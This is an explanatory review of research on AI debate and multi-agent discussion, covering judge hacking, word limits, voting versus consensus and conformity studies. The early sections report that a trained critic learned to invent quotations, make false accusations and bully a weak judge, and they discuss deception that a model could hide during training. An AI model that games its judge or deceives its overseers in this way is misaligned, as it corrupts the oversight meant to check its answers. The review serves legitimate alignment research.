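Without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. If the critic always wins, Alice has no reason to prefer a right answer. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over, but Bob could still reason privately for as long as he liked.

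The limits kept the game balanced but didn't make Bob honest. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about whether a question involved real or complex numbers, and used bold text and capital letters to demand a verdict in his favour. With 150 words he became more aggressive, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

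Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. This weakens the case for debate as a general method. They found suitable limits by using questions with an answer key, which let them see when accuracy fell. For other tasks, developers would have to choose limits without that check. A subtle error in a long research report might also take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit that stops Bob from bullying the judge could also prevent him from explaining the error.

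In another experiment, spotting an error was easier to learn than persuading a judge of it. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained only Bob, using the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

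This makes it harder to say whether the critic should be trained at all. Arcadia Alignment found that ordinary critics were enough in its best-of-N tests, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than the baseline, and perhaps worse. During training, Alice can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as she learns the judge's weaknesses. There is much less opportunity for this when selecting among 50 existing solutions. But the two experiments used different models as fixed critics, so the difference in results may have other causes.

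### A weaker judge and another speech

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC. Letting Alice rebut the critique slowed it further and raised her accuracy on the test questions to nearly what it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

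In preliminary runs, the extra speech made no difference with the standard judge. A judge who can check the mathematics has less need for a second opinion on Bob's critique than one who can't. This is encouraging for debate, because future judges may be much weaker than the models they supervise.

The speeches were less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. When Alice could reply, she also made accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematical details than it had after a single critique. Alice's reply may have helped it discount Bob's false claims, even though she did not argue carefully.

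### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she did, though sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But as training continued, she started solving the problems correctly, apparently because it was easier to convince a judge with a right answer than with a deliberate mistake. Her peak accuracy came close to that of an Alice with ordinary instructions.

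This happened in the baseline as well as in debate, so an opponent wasn't necessary to overcome the instruction. Debate again had the advantage afterward, as the judge remained more reliable and Alice reached a higher peak.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. He invented errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in a debate with ordinary instructions. Her answers can therefore improve even when the critic is dishonest and the judge often errs, as long as the rewards still favour right answers on the whole.

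Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. The instruction conflicted with the reward from the start, so training rewarded Alice for ignoring it. The experiment wouldn't detect a model that had learned to deceive and recognised when it was in training, because such a model could behave correctly there and earn the full reward.

### Why one judge held up and the other did not

The results of the Qwen and Google DeepMind experiments seem to conflict: the judge became much less reliable in one and stayed fairly reliable in the other. Kenton and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the questions. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise good solutions to them. The researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve its questions and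 to criticise solutions.

A critic that sees mostly right answers has few real errors to report. If it is rewarded when answers are rejected, bluffing is the obvious strategy to learn. On harder questions, finding real errors is rewarded more often. This explanation is plausible, but Gemini's Bob also saw mostly right answers later in training, and it too learned to attack them.

The judge and the rules probably mattered too. The Llama judge was much weaker than Flash Lite, and when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, it also accepted bluffs. Their main runs limited Bob to at most 150 words, while the Qwen critic could write several hundred. When they removed the limit, their critic also dominated the debate. The critic spoke last in both experiments, so speaking last can't by itself explain the difference.

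The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, debate made the proposer more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts alone did, and the critic learned to manipulate the judge when it could. Nobody has yet varied the questions, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

### How far the result can be trusted

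Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times, debate four times and training on the answer key once. The four debate runs used different word limits or instructions, and the researchers pooled them after checking that they behaved similarly. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. This figure is overconfident, as they acknowledge, because the calculation treats every sampled solution as independent, although solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

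The 45% is even less certain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two peaks stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The interval is also too narrow because it is based on the same assumption of independence.

Training speed may explain some of the difference in judge hacking. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's first answer. She learned more slowly than in the baseline, so she may have just taken longer to discover tricks. Slower learning can't easily explain the benefit of the extra speech with the weakened judge, because that result came from comparing two kinds of debate. Running the baseline at debate's learning rate would help separate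 the effect of training speed from the effect of debate itself.

Other simple changes to training didn't work. Asking Alice to number her steps seemed to make the judge's task easier, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Having the judge compare two solutions also led to faster judge hacking. So we can't assume that any extra structure would have produced the same gains as a critic.

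All three of the main 2026 experiments used mathematics, programming or puzzles, where an answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues graded only the final answer, not the reasoning. A judge can't calculate which of two research plans is wiser, and persuasive language may count for more in such a dispute. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing tasks like this with small models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, to estimate whether the answers improve. That would extend the evidence beyond mathematics, but the stronger model could share the judge's mistakes, as judges from different model families did in Zhou's experiment.

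## What happens when several models discuss until they agree?

When several models discuss a question, they usually end up agreeing, and their shared answer is right more often than a single model's answer. Most of this improvement comes from starting with several answers. In most tests, a majority vote among the models' first answers does about as well as a discussion, and sometimes better.

### How the discussion works

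Du and colleagues mostly used copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The copies answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own for a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagreed at the end, the majority answer became the final one.

In the treasure-chest problem, one copy gave both wrong answers. It first answered 225, changed to 560 after reading another copy's correct solution, and gave the correct answer, 595, a round later.

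In one of the cases where every copy started out wrong, three copies calculated 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18 as 378, −351 and −357. After reading one another's answers, two of them gave the right answer, −293.

Du and colleagues compared discussion with a single copy, a copy that reviewed its own answer, and a vote among several copies:

| Task | One copy | One copy, after review | Majority vote | Discussion |
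|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions | 63.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

Discussion did best on every task, but on school mathematics and exam questions its lead over voting was only about as large as the reported uncertainty in each figure.

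The copies were rather "agreeable", and Du and colleagues thought this might come from training on human approval. A prompt that presented the other copies' answers as additional advice slowed agreement and led to better final answers. The copies also grew more confident from round to round, but Du and colleagues noted that what they agreed on was not necessarily correct.

### Telling one model to disagree

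In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that a model reviewing its own work tends to stick to its first answer even when that answer is wrong. In their method, one model answers, a second has to disagree and give its own answer, and a third acts as judge. After each round, the judge either accepts an answer or asks for another round.

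This is closer to judged debate than to a discussion aimed at agreement. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found no accepted definition of the term. Researchers disagree on whether the models have to reach a consensus.

In one test question, a small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. The small circle turns four times, because travelling around the large circle adds one turn to the three found by dividing the circumferences. The first model answered three, the second objected and answered four, and the judge sided with the second.

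On 200 trick questions of this sort, the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while majority voting reached 29.5%. But the researchers had chosen questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong, so telling a model to reject the first answer was already likely to help. The same instruction could lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

In translation tests, models told to disagree on every point did worse than models told to disagree more moderately. Adding a third debater lowered human ratings of the translations from 3.69 out of 5 to 3.58, and adding a fourth lowered them to 3.49. Liang and colleagues read some of these exchanges and found that the models tended to forget one another's views as the text grew longer.

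### Comparing at equal cost

Du and colleagues compared their discussions with a vote among three answers. But three copies that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so a fair comparison would use a vote among nine. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used the same prompts on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas Du and colleagues had used 100.

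| Answers generated | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | (no discussion yet) |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

With nine answers, voting beat discussion by 5.2 points, and the second round of revision added nothing. Huang and colleagues concluded that discussion is a way of making several answers consistent, much like a vote counted by the models.

Smit and colleagues reported in 2024 that discussion did no better than advanced methods using a single model and its results were sensitive to the settings, according to *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025).

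Choi and colleagues also found that whether discussion or voting scored higher could depend on how software extracted the final answer from a model's text. With the extraction rules from earlier work, discussion scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When every model had to write its answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. Some of the early advantage of discussion may therefore have come from software that misread correct answers.

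### Splitting the gain into voting and discussion

A typical discussion ends with a vote, so its gain over a single model has two parts. Choi and colleagues measured them separately by holding a vote before anyone had spoken and another after the discussion. They used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. These are the average scores when every copy could read every other copy's answers:

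| Model | One copy | Vote before discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.9 points and Llama's by 10.4, but two rounds of discussion then lowered each by about three points. Qwen's loss came entirely from simple arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% to 76%. On the other six sets, its vote averaged 73.2% before discussion and 73.4% after. Llama lost about 2.5 points even without the arithmetic questions.

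These models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters. In more limited tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two rounds of discussion scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within two points of each other on four tasks. Discussion scored slightly higher than voting on medical questions, 84.2% against 82.4%, when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

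### Why beliefs may stay flat on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of how the participants change their beliefs. The model resembles Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. It works as if each participant had a bag of balls, each standing for one possible answer. To answer, the participant draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads everybody's answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to the bag for each. An answer that many participants gave therefore becomes more likely in the next round.

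In the paper's terms, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the probabilities of several options. Adding balls is then a standard Bayesian update.

Suppose three participants each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After the first answers, every bag holds eight balls:

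| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | Each participant's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each case happens, is exactly 60%. The chance of being right rises by an average of 7 percentage points in about 65% of discussions and falls by an average of 12 points in the other 35%.

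The same happens with other numbers. If a bag holds n balls and a share p of them are right, it contains np right balls. A participant who reads m answers, each right with probability p, adds mp right balls on average. The new expected share is (np + mp)/(n + m), which equals p.

A quantity that behaves like this is called a **martingale**. Its expected next value is its current value, whatever has happened so far. A standard example is a gambler's money when every bet is fair. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but past results never make the next bet favourable.

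Voting, by contrast, can make a group more or less accurate than its members. If three participants are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. In Choi and colleagues' theorem, this advantage grows with the number of voters until the majority is almost certainly right, provided that each participant is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting makes the group less accurate. When three participants are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

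The bags example also shows why a vote after discussion can be less accurate than a vote before it. The vote is right 64.8% of the time at the start, 64.2% after one round and 63.9% after two. Each participant is still as accurate on average, but all three have now read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

### How well the theory fits

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking how often the five copies were right individually, before any vote. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on three of the seven sets:

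| Round | Formal logic | GSM8K | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 72.7% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 72.4% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 41.6% | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 40.5% | 72.9% | 83.4% |

They describe the results as essentially flat. That description fits common sense and three other sets, where accuracy changed by about a point or less. But accuracy fell by 8.9 points on formal logic and by about 4.5 on GSM8K and arithmetic. The logic set has only 126 questions, so chance may explain part of that drop.

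The table probably omits an even larger drop, because it starts at round 1 and the paper counts the independent first answers as round 0. A single copy of Qwen scored 87.1% on GSM8K, almost ten points more than the copies averaged in round 1. On arithmetic, a single copy scored 81.4%, compared with 54.0% in round 1. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy in mathematics, which a theory of neutral drift doesn't explain.

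Another check fits the theory better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of the same logic discussion five times and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before that round. The two differed by at most 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof requires that the answers a participant reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds when all participants start with the same beliefs and everyone reads everyone, and trivially when nobody reads anybody else. It can fail when participants see only their neighbours. Suppose three participants stand in a line, each starts with a 50% belief in the correct answer, and only the first answers correctly. After reading the answers visible to them, the first, middle and last participants hold beliefs of 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle participant reads all three, and their average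 of 38.3% is below its own 40%, so its expected accuracy falls slightly.

The proof also fails for participants that start with different beliefs. Choi and colleagues show that the group's overall belief still does not change if everyone reads everyone and all hold their beliefs equally firmly. If the better-informed participants hold theirs more firmly, discussion can help. Suppose one participant's bag holds nine right balls out of ten and another's holds two out of four, so they are right 70% of the time on average. After one exchange, the first can expect to be right 86.7% of the time and the second 56.7%, which raises their average to 71.7%. The average would fall if the firmer participant were the less accurate one. Du and colleagues found that it was hard to change copies' minds about facts they were sure of, which helps only if they are right.

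The theorem's most important omission is the quality of the arguments. Its participants only count answers, so a brilliant argument for 595 and a careless one for 560 each add one ball. If sound reasoning persuades models more often than faulty reasoning does, discussion will raise accuracy, and the theorem does not contradict this. Counting can't explain the arithmetic discussion in which three wrong answers led to two right ones, because reading three wrong answers should have made the right one less likely.

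### Why models change their answers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated three possible reasons a model might change its answer. It was asked to think again, it saw that others disagreed, or it read their arguments. They gave 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the other copies' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

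This produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question:

| When the copy changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Not alone, but when it saw the others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only when it also saw their reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In the last two rows, the copy switched to an answer that another copy had given. In most of the remaining cases, the copy never changed its answer.

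37% of the copies changed their answers without hearing from anyone else. A study that counted every change during a discussion as persuasion would have wrongly attributed many of these changes to the discussion. Some were probably random, since GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Of the 3,277 copies that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. It can be rational, because other answers are evidence even without reasons, and these switches corrected slightly more mistakes than they caused. The copies that changed only after reading the reasoning did slightly worse, correcting 146 mistakes and making 166 new ones.

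Models seem to have some preference for the truth. Hao and colleagues compared copies of a model whose original answers had equal support from the other copies. When copies saw only each other's answers, about 33% of wrong copies with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer, while about 24% of right copies switched to a wrong one. When they also saw each other's reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. This contradicts the idea that models only count answers. But a wrong model can't adopt a right answer that nobody has given, and 49% of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when alone had no correct peer.

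GPT-4o's accuracy still depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. When the researchers wrote the answers for four peers themselves, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time if none of the peers was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were.

Individual copies got 45.9% of their answers to the disputed questions right after reading the others' reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But discussion didn't improve the majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, even though discussion used 57% more text. The majority was right only with discussion on 107 questions, and only with reconsidering alone on another 107.

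Individual accuracy can rise without changing any group decision. If three copies of a model are right and two are wrong, the majority vote is already correct. If the other two switch to the right answer after discussion, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer stays the same.

Arguments can also mislead. In another test, Hao and colleagues chose cases where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.4% of the time when it came without an explanation, and 87.0% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation written for that question. With the same materials, adding the explanation raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The explanations were longer as well as more specific, so length may also have contributed to the increase.

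All these discussions had a single round, and GPT-4o is an old model. Models that reason at length before answering may be harder to sway. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed only 2% to 6% of its answers, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size that didn't reason at length. Discussion still seems to have lost a few right answers. The share of questions that at least one copy of the reasoning model got right fell from 75% to 73% on one set and from 93% to 91% on another. When the copies reconsidered alone, the share stayed at 75% on the first set and rose to 94% on the second.

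### Giving in without dropping the premise

A model that joins the majority may have changed only its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this inside four models. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After the model answered correctly by itself, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to answer again.

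Ni and Zou used a tool called the Jacobian lens to examine the model's internal activity just before its second answer. The lens translates activity in the intermediate layers into words the model is inclined to produce. They checked whether the original premise, here Spain, was among the 100 highest-ranked entries in the model's vocabulary. Their score is how often this happened minus how often an unrelated premise appeared there. A score of 0 means the two premises appeared equally often, and the maximum is 1.

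The table gives the scores for models that gave in to the majority. In a second version of the test, the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer from it:

| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
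| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the original premise was often still present in the model when it stated the majority's answer. Llama showed almost no trace of it until the researchers hid its earlier answer. With their earlier answers hidden, the models could still work out the premise from the question, so they weren't simply copying it from what they had said before.

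Ni and Zou claim that these models represented the premise, not that they believed it, so the result doesn't show that the models privately disagreed. A model that reads about the Sagrada Família may represent Spain whatever answer it is about to give. It doesn't always do so, however. When a coordinator told the models which answer to report, the score fell to 0.25 for the smaller Qwen model and to nearly zero for the others. Because representing a premise is different from believing it, a low score also doesn't prove that a model has dropped the premise.

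In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. Strengthening an unrelated premise did this in 8% and 9% of cases. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

The peers in these tests repeated one scripted sentence, and the questions covered only facts that the model knew, which were between 3% and 9% of the dataset. How often models gave in varied by subject, and three of the four never gave in on questions about capitals. In free discussions among three copies of the same model, only Llama gave in often enough to measure, and its score was 0.20.

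Ni and Zou tested whether counting models' internal answers instead of their stated ones would improve decisions in the free discussions, as it might if models keep the right premise. After the first exchange, a vote on stated answers was slightly more accurate for all four models. For the smaller Qwen model, for example, it was 76% accurate, compared with 71% for a vote on internal answers.

### What agreement is evidence of

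Agreement among models is stronger evidence that an answer is right before they discuss it than after. For example, if three models each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree at the start 28% of the time, and they will be right in 77% of those cases. If they then talk until the minority joins the majority, they will always agree but will be right only 64.8% of the time, the same as if they had taken a majority vote on their first answers.

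Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell whether the models agreed from the start or one of them gave in. Keeping the first answers preserves that information and makes it possible to choose among those answers later.

Even agreement at the start is weaker evidence than 77% suggests, because copies of one model are trained on the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. It may mainly reflect the model's confidence in its answer. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence still, because a popular answer or a persuasive argument can produce it even when the answer is wrong. It would be stronger evidence if models gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. In Hao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, the difference was only eight or nine percentage points, and it appeared only when another copy already had the right answer.

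## In a group of models, does selecting an answer work better than converging on one?

Selecting an answer can preserve a correct minority view that a group would lose by converging, but only if the selector can recognise that the view is right. A majority vote can't do this because it only counts how many models support each answer. Direct comparisons between voting and consensus give different results on different tasks. Researchers have also designed discussions that protect minority answers, but most of the gains they report are relative to votes that use much less compute.

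### One question, six endings

Suppose five models answer the treasure-chest problem as a multiple-choice question. Models 1 to 3 choose 560, model 4 chooses the right answer, 595, and model 5 chooses 225. Each also states how likely it thinks each option is:

| | 560 | 595 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 4 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Model 5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
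| Average of all five | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The group could finish in any of these ways:

| Ending | Outcome here | How the group can lose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Probably 560 | Model 4 gives in to the majority |
| Majority vote | 560, with three votes of five | Too few models chose 595 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 560, by 2.1 to 0.9 | Three fairly sure models outweigh one very sure one |
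| A judge picks one answer | 595, if the judge checks the emeralds | The judge finds 560 more convincing |
| Blended answer | 500, if the group averages its numbers | The blend mixes right and wrong answers |
| Set of answers passed to a person | 560 and 595, if the cut-off is 30% | 595 falls below the cut-off, or the person chooses badly |

Weighting by confidence can't help model 4 here, because even complete certainty would give it a weight of only 1. Weights based on past accuracy could differ more, but calculating them requires questions with known answers.

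Merging answers makes more sense for essays than for numbers. A model that merges five essays can take good points from each, though it can also copy a mistake that most of them share.

A judge can read each distinct solution once, so the answer 560 gets no credit for having three supporters. This helps when the majority is wrong but ignores useful evidence when it is right.

### A judge's pick against a vote and a blend

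*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested three of these endings on 42 tasks, six each in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. Three models each wrote a response to every task. For the judge's pick, a panel of three other models compared the responses in pairs. For the vote, each model that had written a response voted for one of the three. For the blend, Claude Sonnet merged the three responses into a new one.

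AI judges then compared the result with a single response from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means the group did no better than one model.

| Team | Ending | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Writers vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blend | 17.9% | 31.2% |
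| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 92.9% | 72.6% |

A win means that AI judges preferred the response, not that it was correct. No people checked the judges' verdicts, and many of the tasks, such as writing a cycle of poems about memory, have no correct answer.

The original judges also scored the responses they had picked, which they tended to favor. When two judges who hadn't picked any responses did the scoring, the first team's lead over a single response shrank from 31 points to 11. The researchers excluded a third independent judge because it rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties.

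Even the smaller lead may not come from working as a group. The comparison was always with Opus, so if the judges preferred another team member's writing style, that model might have done as well alone. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Haiku also raised the win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak response makes the best one easier to spot, but they hadn't planned this comparison. The increase could equally mean that the win rates are a poor measure of quality.

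The poor result for voting doesn't apply to questions with short answers either, because the writers here voted on three long texts. If each had preferred its own, the winner would have been random. The study supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that AI judges prefer a response picked by other AI models to a blend written by one, and it doesn't show that a judge would find 595.

The researchers explain their results with what they call the selection bottleneck. Let M be the average quality of a team's responses, O the average quality of its best response, and s the selector's skill, which is 0 for a random pick and 1 for always finding the best. They assume that the chosen response has an expected quality of

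Q = sO + (1 − s)M

The varied team outscores a team of identical models when the selector's skill, s, is greater than (B − M)/(O − M), where B is the identical team's score, M is the average score of the varied team's responses, and O is the average score of its best response. If B is 70, M is 60 and O is 80, the selector needs a skill above 0.5. The varied team scores 74 with a skill of 0.7 and 66 with a skill of 0.3.

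This helps explain why variety can either help or hurt, and the researchers present it as a description of their data rather than a law. It depends on the assumption that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose between. The independent judges did rate all 756 of their comparisons for the identical team as ties, but copies of a model often differ on harder questions. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, picking among 50 drafts from one model raised accuracy on puzzles by about 20 points.

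### Voting and consensus on the same questions

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, used questions with known answers, so their scores measure correctness. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed every question. Under the consensus rules, they worked on a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked.

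| Task | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting, average | Consensus, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist questions) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several steps of reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

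The voting averages leave out approval voting, which produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2. The lead on knowledge tasks is about the same size as the typical variation between runs. The lead on reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0 and the murder mysteries, since consensus and voting tied on StrategyQA.

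On the murder mysteries, voting nearly doubled the score of a single model. Such a large jump may come more from how each rule turns a discussion into a final answer than from the quality of the reasoning. Choi and colleagues found that changing the software that extracts answers could reverse a comparison between discussion and voting.

Voting also took longer than consensus, averaging 3.4 rounds of discussion compared with 1.4, because agents couldn't vote earlier. The extra discussion probably doesn't explain voting's lead, since making agents talk for more rounds before they voted slightly lowered accuracy in a separate test on StrategyQA.

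Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage. Consensus did better on these, especially when all the agents had to agree, while voting did better on the answerable questions. This makes sense, because a vote among proposed answers tends to select one of them even when the passage has no answer.

The best use of these results may be to separate the stages of a discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues found that performance improved by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted its own answer before reading the others'. Agents can do this whether the group then selects an answer or converges on one.

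### Counting the whole discussion

Other researchers keep the discussion but change how the group counts answers or what its members read. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) did both in *FREE-MAD*. In their anti-conformity prompt, they describe a setting where some of the other agents are adversaries, and they instruct each agent to compare the answers carefully and change its own only if that answer is clearly wrong.

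Their scoring rule then uses every answer given during the discussion instead of only the last ones:

1. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points.
2. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20 points to it.
3. An agent that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and adds 30 to its new one.
4. Later changes count for less. The points are halved in the first round of discussion and divided by three in the next.

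Switching counts as evidence because the prompt tells agents to switch only for good reasons. But first answers still count heavily. Suppose model 4 in the earlier example persuades one of the three models that chose 560 to switch to its answer. The last answers are tied at two each, but 560 leads on points by 67.5 to 45.

The rule is better at keeping an answer that starts with most of the support. If four of five models begin with 595 and two of them then switch to the fifth model's answer, 560, a vote on the last answers picks 560. The rule picks 595, which scores 75 against 60 for 560. A vote on the first answers would also have picked 595.

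Cui and colleagues tested both changes on eight sets of questions in mathematics, logic and knowledge. After one round of discussion, average accuracy was:

| Prompt | Vote on the last answers | Score for the whole discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Anti-conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Scoring added 7 to 9 points, while the anti-conformity prompt added only 2 to 3. With scoring, that prompt did worse than the ordinary one on logic and knowledge tasks. Cui and colleagues think a model without the relevant knowledge switches more or less at random when told not to conform, so it may do better by following the others.

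This comparison doesn't include a vote on the first answers, which could have provided much of the benefit, so it doesn't show how much is gained over a plain vote using the same compute. Most of the groups also had four members, so their last votes could end in ties. The ordinary method breaks ties arbitrarily, while the scores would break many of them using information from earlier rounds.

### Filtering what the models read

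Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, left the final vote alone and filtered the messages between rounds. Their method, diversity-aware retention (DAR), works as follows:

1. Each agent answers, and the program finds the majority answer.
2. Another model reads the answers and lists the agents who differ most from one another and from the majority.
3. The program passes on those agents' messages unchanged, with a measure of how uncertain each agent was and the majority answer.
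4. The agents revise their answers, and after the last round they vote.

The filtering model returns only a list of agents, so it can't rewrite anyone's argument. In the five-model example, it might pass on one message for each answer. The right answer and the wrong answer 225 would then each make up a third of what the other models read, instead of a fifth.

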